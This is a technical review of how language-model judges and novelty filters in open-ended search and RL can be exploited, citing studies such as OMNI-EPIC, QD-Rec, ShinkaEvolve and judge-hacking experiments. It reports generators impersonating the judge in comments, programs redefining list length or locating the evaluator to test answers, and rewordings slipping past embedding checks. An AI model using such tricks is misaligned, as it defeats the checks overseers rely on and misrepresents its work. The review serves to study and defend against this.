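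Reinforcement learning needs the most judge calls. In Yue and Vance's experiments, a judge scored up to 30,720 answers in one training run, so a live jury of five would have needed up to 153,600 calls. Yue and Vance avoided this by computing the jury's verdicts once, on the untrained model's answers, and reusing them as a fixed answer key. An open-ended search can't do the same, because its candidates don't exist until the search produces them.

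An ensemble doesn't always need to run every judge on every candidate. If five judges decide by majority vote, the system can stop as soon as three agree. It could also have one judge screen all the candidates and show only the best few to the others. But the screening judge is then exposed to the full selection pressure alone, and if candidates that exploit it fill the shortlist, the other judges can only choose among those.

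## Keeping the generator separate from the evaluator

Adding judges helps little if the generator shares their blind spots or can infer what they reward. When one model both writes and scores a story, the same bias that leads it to write a clichéd twist can lead it to score the twist highly. Designers can reduce this risk by using different models for the two jobs, hiding the judge's instructions and scores from the generator, or replacing the judge with a calculation.

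### Degrees of separation

| Set-up | What it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Nothing | Everything below |
| Same model, fresh prompt | Exploits that rely on the judge having read the earlier drafts and feedback | The model's preference for its own writing, and blind spots it has in both roles |
| Another model of the same family | Quirks of one particular version | A preference for the family's style |
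| A model of another family | Preference for its own or its family's style | Shared errors, which most language models make |
| A judge whose prompt, scores and files the generator cannot see | Writing to the stated criteria, and tampering with the scoring | Exploits that the search finds by trial and error |
| A check that is not a language model | Persuasive wording | Loopholes in the check |

Whichever models they choose, designers can hide the judge's prompt and scores from the generator and add a calculated check, but they can't hide the verdicts completely. OMNI-EPIC's generator never sees a score, but it reads examples from an archive that, apart from a few seed tasks, contains only tasks the judge accepted. If tasks with moving platforms keep passing, more of the examples will have moving platforms, and the generator will probably propose more of them.

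### How separate the roles are in OMNI-EPIC

OMNI-EPIC uses models from different companies for its two main roles. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus invents the tasks and writes their code, while OpenAI's GPT-4o judges whether they are interesting. Faldor and colleagues also list GPT-4o as the success detector, but they explain that the actual check is a function in the task's code, which Claude 3 Opus writes. GPT-4o also handles "task reflection", which appears to be the revision of tasks that an agent failed to learn, so the model that judges interestingness also helps write those tasks.

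The separation is weaker in other respects. Both prompts define "interesting" in nearly the same words, so the generator's prompt reveals the judge's criteria. The judge's only evidence is the code and description that the generator produces.

One task in the illustrated run is described as starting a chain reaction in a row of ten dominoes. The success function returns "true" as soon as any domino moves downwards faster than a small threshold, so a robot that topples a single domino would pass. Such a judge has to catch flaws like this. A careful reader of the code could notice it, but the judge is prompted only to assess whether the task is interesting.

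In that run the judge rejected 1 of 23 tasks. As an estimate of the rejection rate this is very loose, with a 95% interval from 0.1% to 22%. Even an exact rate would mix up three unknowns. If a fraction $w$ of the proposed tasks is worthless, and the judge rejects a share $a$ of the worthless tasks and a share $b$ of the good ones, the rejection rate is

$$r = wa + (1-w)b.$$

A 4% rejection rate could mean that 4% of the generator's tasks are worthless and the judge catches them all, or that half are worthless and the judge catches only 8% of those. In the second case, nearly half of the accepted tasks are worthless. Either way, the judge rejected few tasks, so the archive's quality, good or bad, came almost entirely from the generator. Learning more about the judge would require giving it tasks of known quality, such as near-copies of archived ones, and counting how many it rejects.

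The comparisons between versions of the system don't isolate the judge's effect either. Faldor and colleagues ran a version without any model of interestingness, and it did worse than the full system. But that version lacked both the judge and the instruction in the generator's prompt to propose interesting tasks, so the difference could come from either.

A foundation model also helped to grade the system's progress. The metric, ANNECS-OMNI, counts tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard, that the system eventually solves, and that a foundation model rates as interesting given the tasks already solved. Dropping the last condition left OMNI-EPIC's count unchanged, so the grader rated every learned task as interesting. This is weak evidence that the tasks were interesting, because a foundation model had already screened each of them on nearly the same criterion. OMNI-EPIC's lead over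 the other versions doesn't depend on the grader, though, because it also led on the count without that condition.

### Models that favour their own writing

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave early evidence of *self-preference*, a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good text from others. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarised news articles, then compared their own summaries with ones by another model or a person. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, because the models often changed their answer when the order was reversed (25% of the time for GPT-4 and 89% for Llama 2).

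GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 all leaned towards their own summaries. Better writing can't explain why both models in a pair, such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, leaned towards their own summaries of the same articles. The effect was less consistent when the models rated one summary at a time, which is closer to what most interestingness judges do. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still showed signs of it, but Llama 2 gave similar scores to summaries from every source.

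Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favour their own text because they recognise it. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from others 73.5% of the time without fine-tuning. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries, self-preference rose linearly with recognition. Swapping the author labels made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prefer whichever summary carried their own name, but only on one of the two datasets. The researchers regard this as evidence of a causal link but not proof.

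Later work suggests that self-preference doesn't come only from judges recognising their own answers, so hiding the author's name and using a sister model may not be enough to prevent it. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared how models ranked their own answers to medical questions with how outside judges ranked the same answers. Every judge placed its own answer higher than the outsiders did. Judges favoured answers from their own family by about as much, so a sister model would have offered little protection. Removing the scoring rubric left the bias in place for seven of the eight judges. Revealing the authors' identities reduced the bias by about 8%, when one would expect an increase. Hiding author labels is still easy and sensible, since *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that they push judges in both directions, but it doesn't remove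 self-preference.

Some studies reviewed in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges favour their own model family even after adjusting for answer quality. Others found that judges favour models that behave like them, whichever company made them. This limits how much switching to another company's model can help, and no change of model removes the errors common to all language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes the same point about using several judge models.

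Self-preference doesn't change the ranking in a search loop if one generator writes every candidate and the judge overrates them all by the same amount. This constant bias still does harm when the judge applies a fixed standard, as OMNI-EPIC's does, because more worthless items pass. It also does harm when the archive mixes work from several authors. A bias that varies between candidates would be worse. Wataoka and colleagues (2024), whom *Who Judges Matters* cites, connect self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. If judges favour text they predict easily, they will tend to mark down surprising candidates, which are the ones an open-ended search most needs to keep. Nobody seems to have measured this effect in a search loop.

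### When writer and judge share a conversation

A judge can also go wrong because of what it has already read. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) had one model act as both author and judge of college application essays. For each of 23 essays written by people, the judge scored the essay and suggested changes, the author rewrote it, and the two repeated this five times. Human annotators then scored the drafts using the same rubric. They did not see the conversation, and none scored more than one draft from the same series of revisions.

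When GPT-3.5 both wrote and judged the essays, the judge's scores rose well above the human ones, and the human scores fell at the last revision. When a separate copy of the same model scored each draft without seeing the conversation, its scores stayed close to the human ones. So the model could score these essays reasonably well, but seeing the conversation made its scores less accurate.

Whether the author and judge shared the same history mattered more than how much they had. Each was given either one or three earlier rounds. When both were given the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and more so with three rounds than with one. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the numbers differed, even though one role still had three rounds. With 23 essays, however, a modest gap could have gone undetected. The problem was smaller with GPT-4.

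The results also varied by criterion. Scores from both the judge and the humans rose steadily for grammar and punctuation, but the human scores for depth (which covered how unique the ideas were), detail and style levelled off or fell. An interestingness judge mostly has to assess qualities like these last three.

A fresh prompt therefore looks like an easy and worthwhile precaution. But the copy that scored each draft alone had no influence on the essays. In a search loop, a freshly prompted judge does influence what survives, so the search can still find the judge's blind spots. Pan and colleagues did not test an author and judge from different models.

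### Judge accuracy against the capability gap

Even if the judge is a separate model with a fresh prompt, the designer still has to choose how capable it should be. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) state that exploitation worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the generator being trained. On this view, exploitation depends on the capability gap between the two. The alternative is that it depends on the judge's own accuracy, whatever the generator can do.

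Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate the two explanations. The generators were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on grade-school maths problems. At each step, a generator wrote eight solutions to each of eight problems, and training made the higher-scoring solutions more likely. A frozen judge scored each solution by assessing whether its final answer was right. The judge was given the problem and the solution, but not the correct answer. The study paired eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families with the two generators in twelve combinations.

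Before training, Wang measured each judge's AUC, the probability that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one. The acceptance threshold was set so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers. If $F_0$ is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted at the start and $F$ the share it accepted later, the fooled fraction is

$$h = \frac{F - F_0}{1 - F_0}.$$

The fooled fraction is 0 if the judge has become no easier to fool and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The table gives this fraction over steps 101 to 150, along with the judge's acceptance rate and the generator's true accuracy on 200 problems outside the training set.

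| Judge | Generator | Judge's AUC | Answers accepted, start → step 150 | Answers correct, start → step 150 | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.74 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% | 0.98 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.68 | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% | 0.82 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.81 | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.89 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% | 0.37 |
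| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.87 | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.70 | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 0.84 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% | 0.67 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.76 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% | 0.99 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.83 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% | 0.85 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.70 | not recorded | 61% → 47% | 0.98 |

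Acceptance rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. By step 150, the smallest OLMo judge was accepting nearly every answer from a generator that got 2% right. To check that the training method could work, Wang repeated it using the true answers to set the reward. The larger generator then improved by 5.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6). The smaller one showed no clear gain, so its flat accuracy can't be attributed to the judges.

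Wang and an AI agent read 220 of the accepted wrong answers and found fluent, confident solutions with ordinary mistakes, most often a wrong plan or an arithmetic slip. In one, every step is right until the final sum, which gives 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. The judges already accepted between 16% and 56% of wrong answers before training began, so an open-ended search that only selects among a fixed generator's outputs could find the same weakness, though probably more slowly.

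More accurate judges tended to have lower fooled fractions. The rank correlation between AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), compared with −0.30 for the capability gap (−0.80 to 0.34). Wang also chose two comparisons in advance. In one, the 3B Qwen judge had a larger capability gap over its generator than the 7B judge had over its own, so the gap explanation predicts that the 3B judge should take at least as long to reach a fooled fraction of one half. Instead, it reached that point 3.5 times sooner. The other comparison also went against the gap explanation. But, as Wang acknowledges, twelve pairings with shared judges and generators are too few to separate the explanations formally.

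AUC did not fully predict how easily judges from different families were fooled. The 3B Qwen judge and the 8B Llama judge were equally accurate on the small generator's answers, yet their fooled fractions were 0.82 and 0.67. The Llama judge's independence from the Qwen generators doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the OLMo 7B judge was just as independent and did no better than the 3B Qwen judge, with a fooled fraction of 0.85. The judge that was hardest to fool, Qwen 7B, came from the generators' own family. On this evidence, a designer shouldn't replace an accurate judge with a less accurate one just to use a different family.

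Wang's results conflict less with those of Kenton and colleagues than the competing explanations suggest. Kenton and colleagues trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash against a smaller judge, Flash Lite, which solved about two thirds of the competition-style maths problems. The generator started slightly below that level and soon passed it. When they weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fifty words, exploitation came faster. That change both made the judge less accurate and widened the gap between it and the generator, so the result fits both explanations. Wang mostly used judges at least as large as the generator. The one smaller judge, Qwen3 0.6B, solved the problems about as well as its generator and showed no sign of a gap effect. The claim that the gap itself does damage once the generator is ahead remains untested.

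Kenton and colleagues saw much cruder exploits than Wang's. Their generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 60% of the way through training it did so in almost every answer. A judge that reads free text from the generator can be manipulated this way, whichever company built it.

Their remedy gives the roles opposing incentives. A critic reads each solution and argues against it before the judge decides, and the critic earns whatever reward the generator loses. Generator and critic are the same model with different prompts. With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer, and the generator's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the true answers served as the reward. A critic that was prompted but not trained did no better than having none, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to add one to a search loop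 without training it. Kenton and colleagues also warn that, in subjective domains, it may be much harder for a judge to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one.

### The held-out judge and how it loses its independence

Exploitation could be detected in all these experiments because they had correct answers or human scores. Open-ended search usually has neither, so it needs a held-out judge that scores the archive from time to time without influencing the search. If the scores from the search's own judge rise steadily but the held-out judge's scores don't, the search has probably found an exploit. In the experiment by Pan and colleagues, the copy that scored essays in isolation served roughly this purpose.

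A held-out judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the judge used in training. Wang showed a Llama judge the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges. The answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge, but those that had fooled the larger ones partly did. Liu and colleagues (2026), whom Wang cites, trained models against judges that reason before answering. The models then scored well with a separate, trusted judge, partly by producing adversarial outputs. A model can therefore fool a held-out judge even if it was never trained against that judge.

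People can also do the optimising. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of its system, with different prompts, judges or stopping times, and keeps the one with the best held-out score. Write the average held-out score of version $v$ as

$$\bar s_v = Q_v + B_v + \varepsilon_v,$$

where $Q_v$ is the true average quality, $B_v$ is the amount by which the held-out judge overrates that version's style, and $\varepsilon_v$ is sampling noise. Scoring more items shrinks the noise but leaves $B_v$ unchanged. The team is now selecting on $B_v$, just as the search selects on its own judge's errors. By the selection bound for a single round, the winner's expected $B_v$ can be as high as $\sqrt{2\ln 20}\approx 2.4$ standard deviations. No score ever entered the search, but the held-out judge has helped to shape the result.

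Wang's paper contains a small example of how choosing the best-scoring candidate can overstate its quality. He screened eight measures for predicting how deeply a judge would be fooled, and the winner had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the outcome, compared with 0.76 for plain AUC. On three new judges, the winner's average error was about twice that of AUC (0.188 against 0.095). Three judges are too few to settle which measure is better, but the winner's advantage in screening did not reappear.

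A team that wants to use held-out scores during development can keep a second held-out judge for the final comparison and consult it once. If the team changes the system because the result is disappointing, it will need a new judge for the next final comparison.

### Blind comparison in QD-Rec

*QD-Rec* (Ishida, Makino and Sugiura, 2026) builds several kinds of separation into an open-ended search. The system recommends items from a fixed pool, such as companies that Disney might acquire, and searches for different reasons to choose them. Each candidate pairs an item with a written reason. To prevent self-preference, Claude models write the reasons and GPT-5.6 judges them.

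The judge first compares a candidate with its three nearest neighbours in the archive and decides whether it is novel. A novel candidate enters the archive directly. Otherwise, the judge compares the candidate with its nearest neighbour alone. The system shuffles the two, withholds their earlier scores and doesn't tell the judge which is new. The judge must choose one to keep in the archive, and the system discards the other.

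QD-Rec shuffles the order of the newcomer and the incumbent in each duel, which prevents the judge from favouring an entry for being new or established. The judge may still favour whichever text comes first, but shuffling makes that bias affect newcomers and incumbents equally. The duels also remove a weakness of QDAIF, where a text with a luckily high score keeps its place until something scores higher. In QD-Rec, the old score doesn't count, so the text has to win again to keep its place.

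A blind judge can still fall for persuasive writing, and comparing two texts may make this worse. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the generator exploited the judge faster when the judge saw two solutions side by side than when it saw one. In QD-Rec, an exploit can also succeed without a pairwise comparison, because a weak reason that the judge wrongly calls novel enters the archive whatever its quality.

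Nobody has measured how much the blinding helps, because all the versions of QD-Rec that Ishida and colleagues compared use the same duel. The reported quality scores are also of limited use here, because in three of the four domains they come from the judge that guided the search. The full system had the highest mean score in most of those settings. In the fourth domain, book recommendation, readers' star ratings replaced both the judge's scores and the duel, and the full system and its simpler versions all averaged about 4.1 to 4.2 stars. These similar averages don't prove that the gains in the other domains are exploits, since a reader's rating applies to the book and can't change with the written reason. A held-out judge would have been a more direct test.

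### Are calculated measures safe?

If language models are easy to mislead, one alternative is to score candidates with code. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves programs, works this way. The user supplies an evaluation function that scores every candidate program, and the system cannot modify it. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months.

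Exploits were still a frequent cause of failure. One user found that a program had defined a new kind of list in which "length" meant something else. An evaluation function that measures the length of such a list runs exactly as written but returns a false score. Other programs returned an unexpected type of data that happened to produce a high score. Write-protecting the evaluator keeps the generator from editing its code, but the evaluator still has to process whatever object the generator outputs.

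AlphaEvolve's interface includes an AI critic that looks for known loopholes before a run starts. It caught many common ones, but new ones kept appearing during the search. Users typically found these by looking at the constructions a program produced, such as a plotted arrangement of points, and then restarted with a tighter evaluation function. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many experiments were affected. The users were mathematicians working on problems where a correct score would have meant real progress. No formula measures interestingness that reliably, so a calculated score for it can be wrong even when the code has no loopholes.

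Gangloff's weighted combination of features matched a language model at picking out notable theorems, but single features did worse. The ratio of proof length to statement length, which some systems use alone, ordered about 69% of pairs correctly, compared with 78% for the combination. The features also depend heavily on formal proofs. In ordinary research papers, features of the statement alone were 53% accurate, barely better than chance, while a language model was 67% accurate.

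In a harder test, closer to what a search produces, Gangloff had a language model write dull variants of 1,467 notable theorems, such as special cases and weaker versions. The features ranked the real theorem first in 62% of the groups, but mainly because some of them measured how well the theorem fitted the preceding text in the file, text written to lead up to it. Without those features the figure dropped to 33%, compared with 21% for random choice. On a type of variant missing from the training data, the features did little better than chance. A generator that produces many variants of a good theorem could therefore fill an archive with dull ones.

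The features also look easy to manipulate. Theorems score higher when their proofs are long relative to the statement and draw on several subfields, so a generator could raise the score by adding unnecessary steps to a proof. Gangloff didn't run a search against the features, so we don't know how quickly this would happen.

For definitions, by contrast, how often later results used them predicted their importance better than their form or a language model's opinion did. Gangloff suggests that a search could keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. A generator would find it harder to inflate this measure through wording, but in a closed loop it also writes the later results, so it could use a worthless definition often.

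Calculated measures are still useful because impersonation and flattery don't affect them, and a deterministic acceptance check gives the same answer for the same input. Their weakness lies in the designer's specification rather than the judge's reading, and people can at least inspect and fix a specification.

### What separation costs

Choosing a judge from another company adds no model calls, but it can reduce accuracy if the best available judge belongs to the generator's family. In the QD-Rec experiments, where the proposer and judge came from different companies, a run of 1,000 evaluations cost from about $13 for the simplest version of the system on book recommendation to about $62 for the full system on customer targeting. A held-out judge adds relatively little to the cost if it scores only the final archive. QD-Rec's archives ended with between 54 and 789 entries on average, whereas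 a run with a language-model judge needs at least 2,000 judge calls, one for quality and one for novelty on each candidate.

Hiding the judge's verdicts prevents the generator from learning from its rejections. Faldor and colleagues note that OMNI-EPIC's generator could in principle keep cycling through types of task that the judge always rejects, though they think this unlikely. Showing the generator the judge's reasons would prevent this, but would also show it how to tailor tasks to the judge.

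Training a critic takes more compute. Kenton and colleagues had to cut the learning rate to a quarter, and only half of each training batch went towards improving solutions, so the generator took longer to reach its peak. They also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because the critic otherwise won by writing at length. Wang's whole study, by contrast, took about 67 hours on a single A100 GPU or equivalent, so a team using small models can test how well its own judge resists exploitation before relying on it.

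With calculated measures, most of the effort goes into finding the loopholes. An AlphaEvolve experiment can take thousands of model calls over several days, so the mathematicians tested their evaluation functions on a small scale first and ran short experiments before long ones. They still often had to stop a run, close a loophole and start again.

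## Checking novelty by embedding distance from an archive

Several open-ended searches supplement their judge by measuring the distance between a candidate's embedding and those already in the archive, to check whether the archive already holds something very similar. If the check works, it stops one accepted exploit from leading to hundreds of near-copies, which is the simplest way exploits accumulate.

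### The calculation, with a small example

1. An embedding model converts the candidate into a list of numbers, $x$.
2. The system compares $x$ with the stored embedding $y$ of each archive entry.
3. It picks out the $k$ most similar entries, the candidate's nearest neighbours $N_k(x)$.
4. It accepts or rejects the candidate by a fixed rule, or passes the neighbours to a judge.
5. If the candidate gets in, the system stores $x$ for later comparisons.

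The usual comparison is cosine similarity,

$$\mathrm{sim}(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The simplest rule rejects a candidate if its highest similarity to any entry exceeds a threshold $\eta$. Another rule uses the mean distance to the neighbours,

$$n_k(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{y\in N_k(x)}\bigl(1-\mathrm{sim}(x,y)\bigr),$$

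and rejects candidates for which it is too small.

Suppose an archive holds three robot tasks with invented embeddings of three numbers each: pushing a box onto a red platform at (1, 0, 0), balancing on a beam at (0, 1, 0) and climbing stairs at (0, 0, 1). The search then proposes three candidates. The first copies the box task exactly. The second describes the same task in new words, with a rescue robot delivering supplies to a crimson landing zone. The third changes only "push" to "pull", which takes a different skill.

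| Candidate | Embedding | Highest similarity | Verdict at η = 0.95 | Mean distance, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | Reject | 0.50 |
| Reworded duplicate | (4, 3, 0) | 0.80 | Accept | 0.30 |
| Real variation | (24, 0, 7) | 0.96 | Reject | 0.38 |

The threshold rule accepts the duplicate and rejects the variation. Moving the threshold can't fix this, because the duplicate lies further from the original than the variation does. Mean distance to the $k$ nearest neighbours does even worse. It ranks the exact copy as the most novel of the three, because the copy's second-nearest neighbour is far away. This only happens when the archive is sparse or $k$ is large, but it is a good reason to check the distance to the single nearest neighbour as well as the mean.

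A good embedding model would probably place many rewordings closer to the original than in this example. Still, it shows how rescue language that might impress an interestingness judge can also add enough distance to get the task past the novelty check.

### How ShinkaEvolve, AC/DC and QD-Rec use the neighbours

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025) describes a system that evolves programs towards a numerical goal. The system embeds only the parts of a program that mutation may change, so that shared boilerplate doesn't inflate the similarity between programs. It then compares the new program with others in the same "island", a subpopulation that evolves mostly on its own. If the highest similarity exceeds 0.95, a language model decides whether the new program is meaningfully different.

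AC/DC, the system behind *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution*, evolves language models together with the tasks that test them. Like QD-Rec, it finds the three nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and leaves every decision to a judge. QD-Rec also lets a candidate that isn't novel replace its nearest neighbour by winning the blind duel.

ShinkaEvolve calls its judge only on candidates above the similarity threshold, so the judge can overturn a rejection but never an acceptance. The reworded box task, with a similarity of 0.80, falls below the threshold and would enter the archive unjudged. The judge in AC/DC or QD-Rec would compare it with the original and might recognise it as a rewording, but these methods need a judge call for every candidate.

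Retrieval can also fail. If the archive already holds many rescue-themed tasks, the three nearest neighbours of the reworded box task may all be rescue missions, so the plain version never reaches the judge. An exploit that spreads through the archive as a style of writing could make later duplicates harder to catch.

Smaller differences between the systems also matter for exploitation. AC/DC keeps one database of active tasks and another of all accepted tasks, and it checks novelty against the second, so a task that has dropped out of active use can't return as new. QD-Rec evaluates up to 20 candidates in parallel against a snapshot of the archive, so two identical candidates could both look novel. Ishida and colleagues handle this by using a similarity threshold to filter out near-duplicates after each batch.

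All three systems come from one company, Sakana AI, so the resemblance between them is little evidence that other designs would do worse.

### Does the filter improve a search?

Lange and colleagues tested their filter on a packing problem, in which a program must place 26 circles inside a square to maximize the sum of their radii. They compared a search without the filter, a search that rejected every program with a similarity above 0.95, and a search that added the language-model judge. They describe the gain from the embedding filter as substantial and the further gain from the judge as marginal. They plot these gains as curves but give no numbers.

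Lange and colleagues conclude that embedding similarity is already an effective proxy for novelty, but the evidence supports a narrower claim. Because the judge received only programs above the similarity threshold, its small contribution suggests that it rescued few valuable programs. This is not evidence about duplicates below the threshold, which no judge examined.

A broader test gave less encouraging results. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) tested 12 versions of a simple search, which combined four ways of prompting for new candidates with three ways of choosing parents. Each version ran on five tasks, with and without the filter. In the versions with a judge, Gemini 3.5 Flash could keep a candidate that exceeded the similarity threshold. The table gives average best scores, with 95% intervals, for three of the tasks.

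| Task | No filter | Reject above 0.95 | Above 0.95, with judge | Reject above 0.8 | Above 0.8, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing (higher is better) | 2.44 ± 0.08 | 2.19 ± 0.38 | 2.33 ± 0.23 | 2.34 ± 0.26 | 2.26 ± 0.30 |
| Route through 100 cities (shorter is better) | 1,719 ± 16 | 1,777 ± 29 | 1,744 ± 46 | 1,775 ± 17 | 1,735 ± 37 |
| Cost of a scheduled computing job in dollars (lower is better) | 91.94 ± 2.75 | 95.79 ± 2.98 | 95.93 ± 2.82 | 91.68 ± 2.81 | 94.82 ± 2.75 |

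On the other two tasks, scores hardly moved. The clearest effect in the table is that both plain filters made the routes longer, with intervals that don't overlap the unfiltered one. Adding the judge recovered part of that loss. Across all five tasks and both thresholds, the judge improved the average in five comparisons, worsened it in four and left one unchanged, so there is no sign of a dependable gain.

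Most of these differences could be due to chance. Removing only exact copies gave an average of 2.04 ± 0.44 on circle packing, lower than either similarity filter, even though it can't reject a real variation.

The experiments used different generators and measured search effort differently, which may explain part of their disagreement on circle packing. ShinkaEvolve checks a program before running it, and Lange and colleagues measure its efficiency in program evaluations, so rejected proposals don't count. Sakarvadia and colleagues gave every search the same number of tokens, so rejected proposals used up part of the budget. Their filter also acted only on entry to the population, after the system had generated the candidate.

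The filters generally made the candidates slightly more varied. Diversity, which Sakarvadia and colleagues define as one minus the average pairwise cosine similarity, rose from 0.26 to 0.27 on circle packing when averaged over all the filters, but fell from 0.40 to 0.38 on prompt-writing. They measured diversity with the same embedding models that the filters used, so reworded duplicates that got past a filter would also have raised the diversity score.

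A search doesn't always need more variety. On a task about moving data between cloud providers, even the best runs ended with very similar candidates, because they had found a good approach and were refining it. But all these tasks have a numerical goal, so duplicates matter only if they slow progress towards it. In open-ended search, a duplicate in the archive is a failure in itself, so a novelty filter could be worth having even if it never raised the best score.

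### Copies, first exploits and corrected versions

The check is most useful after an exploit has entered the archive. If a story earned a near-perfect score through a trick of phrasing and the generator copies the whole story with a few words changed, the copies will probably exceed the similarity threshold and be rejected, so the exploit can't fill the archive with near-identical text.

It can still fill the archive with items that share only the trick. Let $u$ be a direction in the embedding space that represents the exploit, and let each item combine it with content of its own,

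$$x_i=\sqrt{c}\,u+\sqrt{1-c}\,w_i,$$

where all the vectors have length 1 and the $w_i$ are at right angles to $u$ and to each other. The similarity between any two items is then exactly $c$. With $c=0.9$, every item passes a threshold of 0.95. An embedding of 512 numbers, the size QD-Rec uses, has room for 511 such items. A real generator couldn't reach all those directions so neatly, but the calculation shows that the threshold limits how closely items resemble each other, not how many of them use the same exploit.

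The first exploit of its kind resembles nothing in the archive. Sakarvadia and colleagues found an example on the cloud task, where a program searched the currently running functions for the evaluator's own so that it could test several answers and submit the best. An honest solution has no reason to contain such code, so a distance check would probably have treated the first program of this kind as novel. They found these exploits by reading programs. Honest solutions levelled off at a score of about 0.01, and the researchers discarded every program that scored above 0.015.

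The filter can also let through a sequence of different exploits, because their embeddings may lie far apart. For example, one task might flatter the judge, another might have a broken success check, and a third might only sound difficult. The filter even steers the search toward new exploits, since it blocks repeats of old ones.

A novelty check based on embedding distance can also block the correction of an exploit. In OMNI-EPIC's domino task, the success check passed a robot that toppled only one domino. A corrected task that requires all ten to fall might differ by a word or two of code. The two embeddings would be so close that a plain distance threshold would reject the correction as a duplicate. QD-Rec's admission rule handles this case better, because a similar but stronger candidate can replace the old entry. ShinkaEvolve's judge could also admit the correction, but the flawed version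 would stay in the archive.

The result then depends on what the judge counts as a difference. ShinkaEvolve's prompt, which Sakarvadia and colleagues reused for their coding tasks, tells the judge to ignore renamed variables, comments and formatting, but to count changed hyperparameters (settings such as a step size) if they could affect performance. A generator could therefore resubmit the same exploit with different constants, and the judge could reasonably call it new.

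### Distance and worth

Noise can lie far from everything in the archive. Take a random direction in a space of 512 dimensions. Its cosine similarity to any fixed embedding averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{512}\approx0.044$. By the same bound that limits the largest of $K$ errors, its expected highest similarity to 1,000 archive entries is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 1000}{512}}\approx 0.16.$$

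Embedding models don't turn gibberish into random directions. If they did, its similarity to archived items would be far below any threshold in use, and it would count as extremely novel. They may instead place most gibberish in one region, in which case the filter could catch the second piece of gibberish, though not the first.

AC/DC checks separately whether a task is worth keeping. After the novelty check, the model that wrote the task tries to solve it, and the system runs the task's scoring function to find errors. AC/DC also removes tasks that none of its models can solve and restores their parent tasks. An impossible task can be very different from the rest of the archive, so a distance check can't filter it out.

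### When the embedding becomes the target

An early blog version of *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, from May 2023, describes a search that optimised an embedding similarity directly. The search evolved reviews of the film *Die Hard* and filled a range of cells from negative to positive. Its quality score was the cosine similarity between a review and the reference phrase "Movie review for the film 'Die Hard'", which the researchers hoped would favour realistic reviews.

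Some reviews instead converged on the reference phrase. After 500 iterations, one of the most positive cells held the text "This is review for the movie Die Hard." This isn't a review, and the language model that rated sentiment had also misplaced it, since it expresses no opinion. The researchers called the convergence a type of reward hacking.

On a larger grid of 400 cells, the evolved texts had a total score of about 136, compared with 42 for texts sampled from a fixed prompt. That total adds up the best similarity score in each cell, so a near-copy of the reference phrase counts as a success, and the problem can't be detected from the total.

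*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, a later paper, reports the same failure in an embedding-guided search for opinion pieces about vegetables. Earlier work had used image and text embeddings to guide a search for pictures of faces, using similarity to measure both quality and diversity. The paper concludes that, for natural language, pretrained scorers of this kind are more prone to reward hacking than prompted judges. The advantage is only relative, because the prompted judge was also less reliable on the texts it scored highest.

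A novelty check uses the same similarity with the opposite sign, so it rewards distance from the archive. The generator has more ways to exploit this than a reward for closeness to a reference phrase, where the one obvious exploit is to copy the phrase. Many changes would increase the distance, including odd vocabulary, irrelevant detail or a switch to another language.

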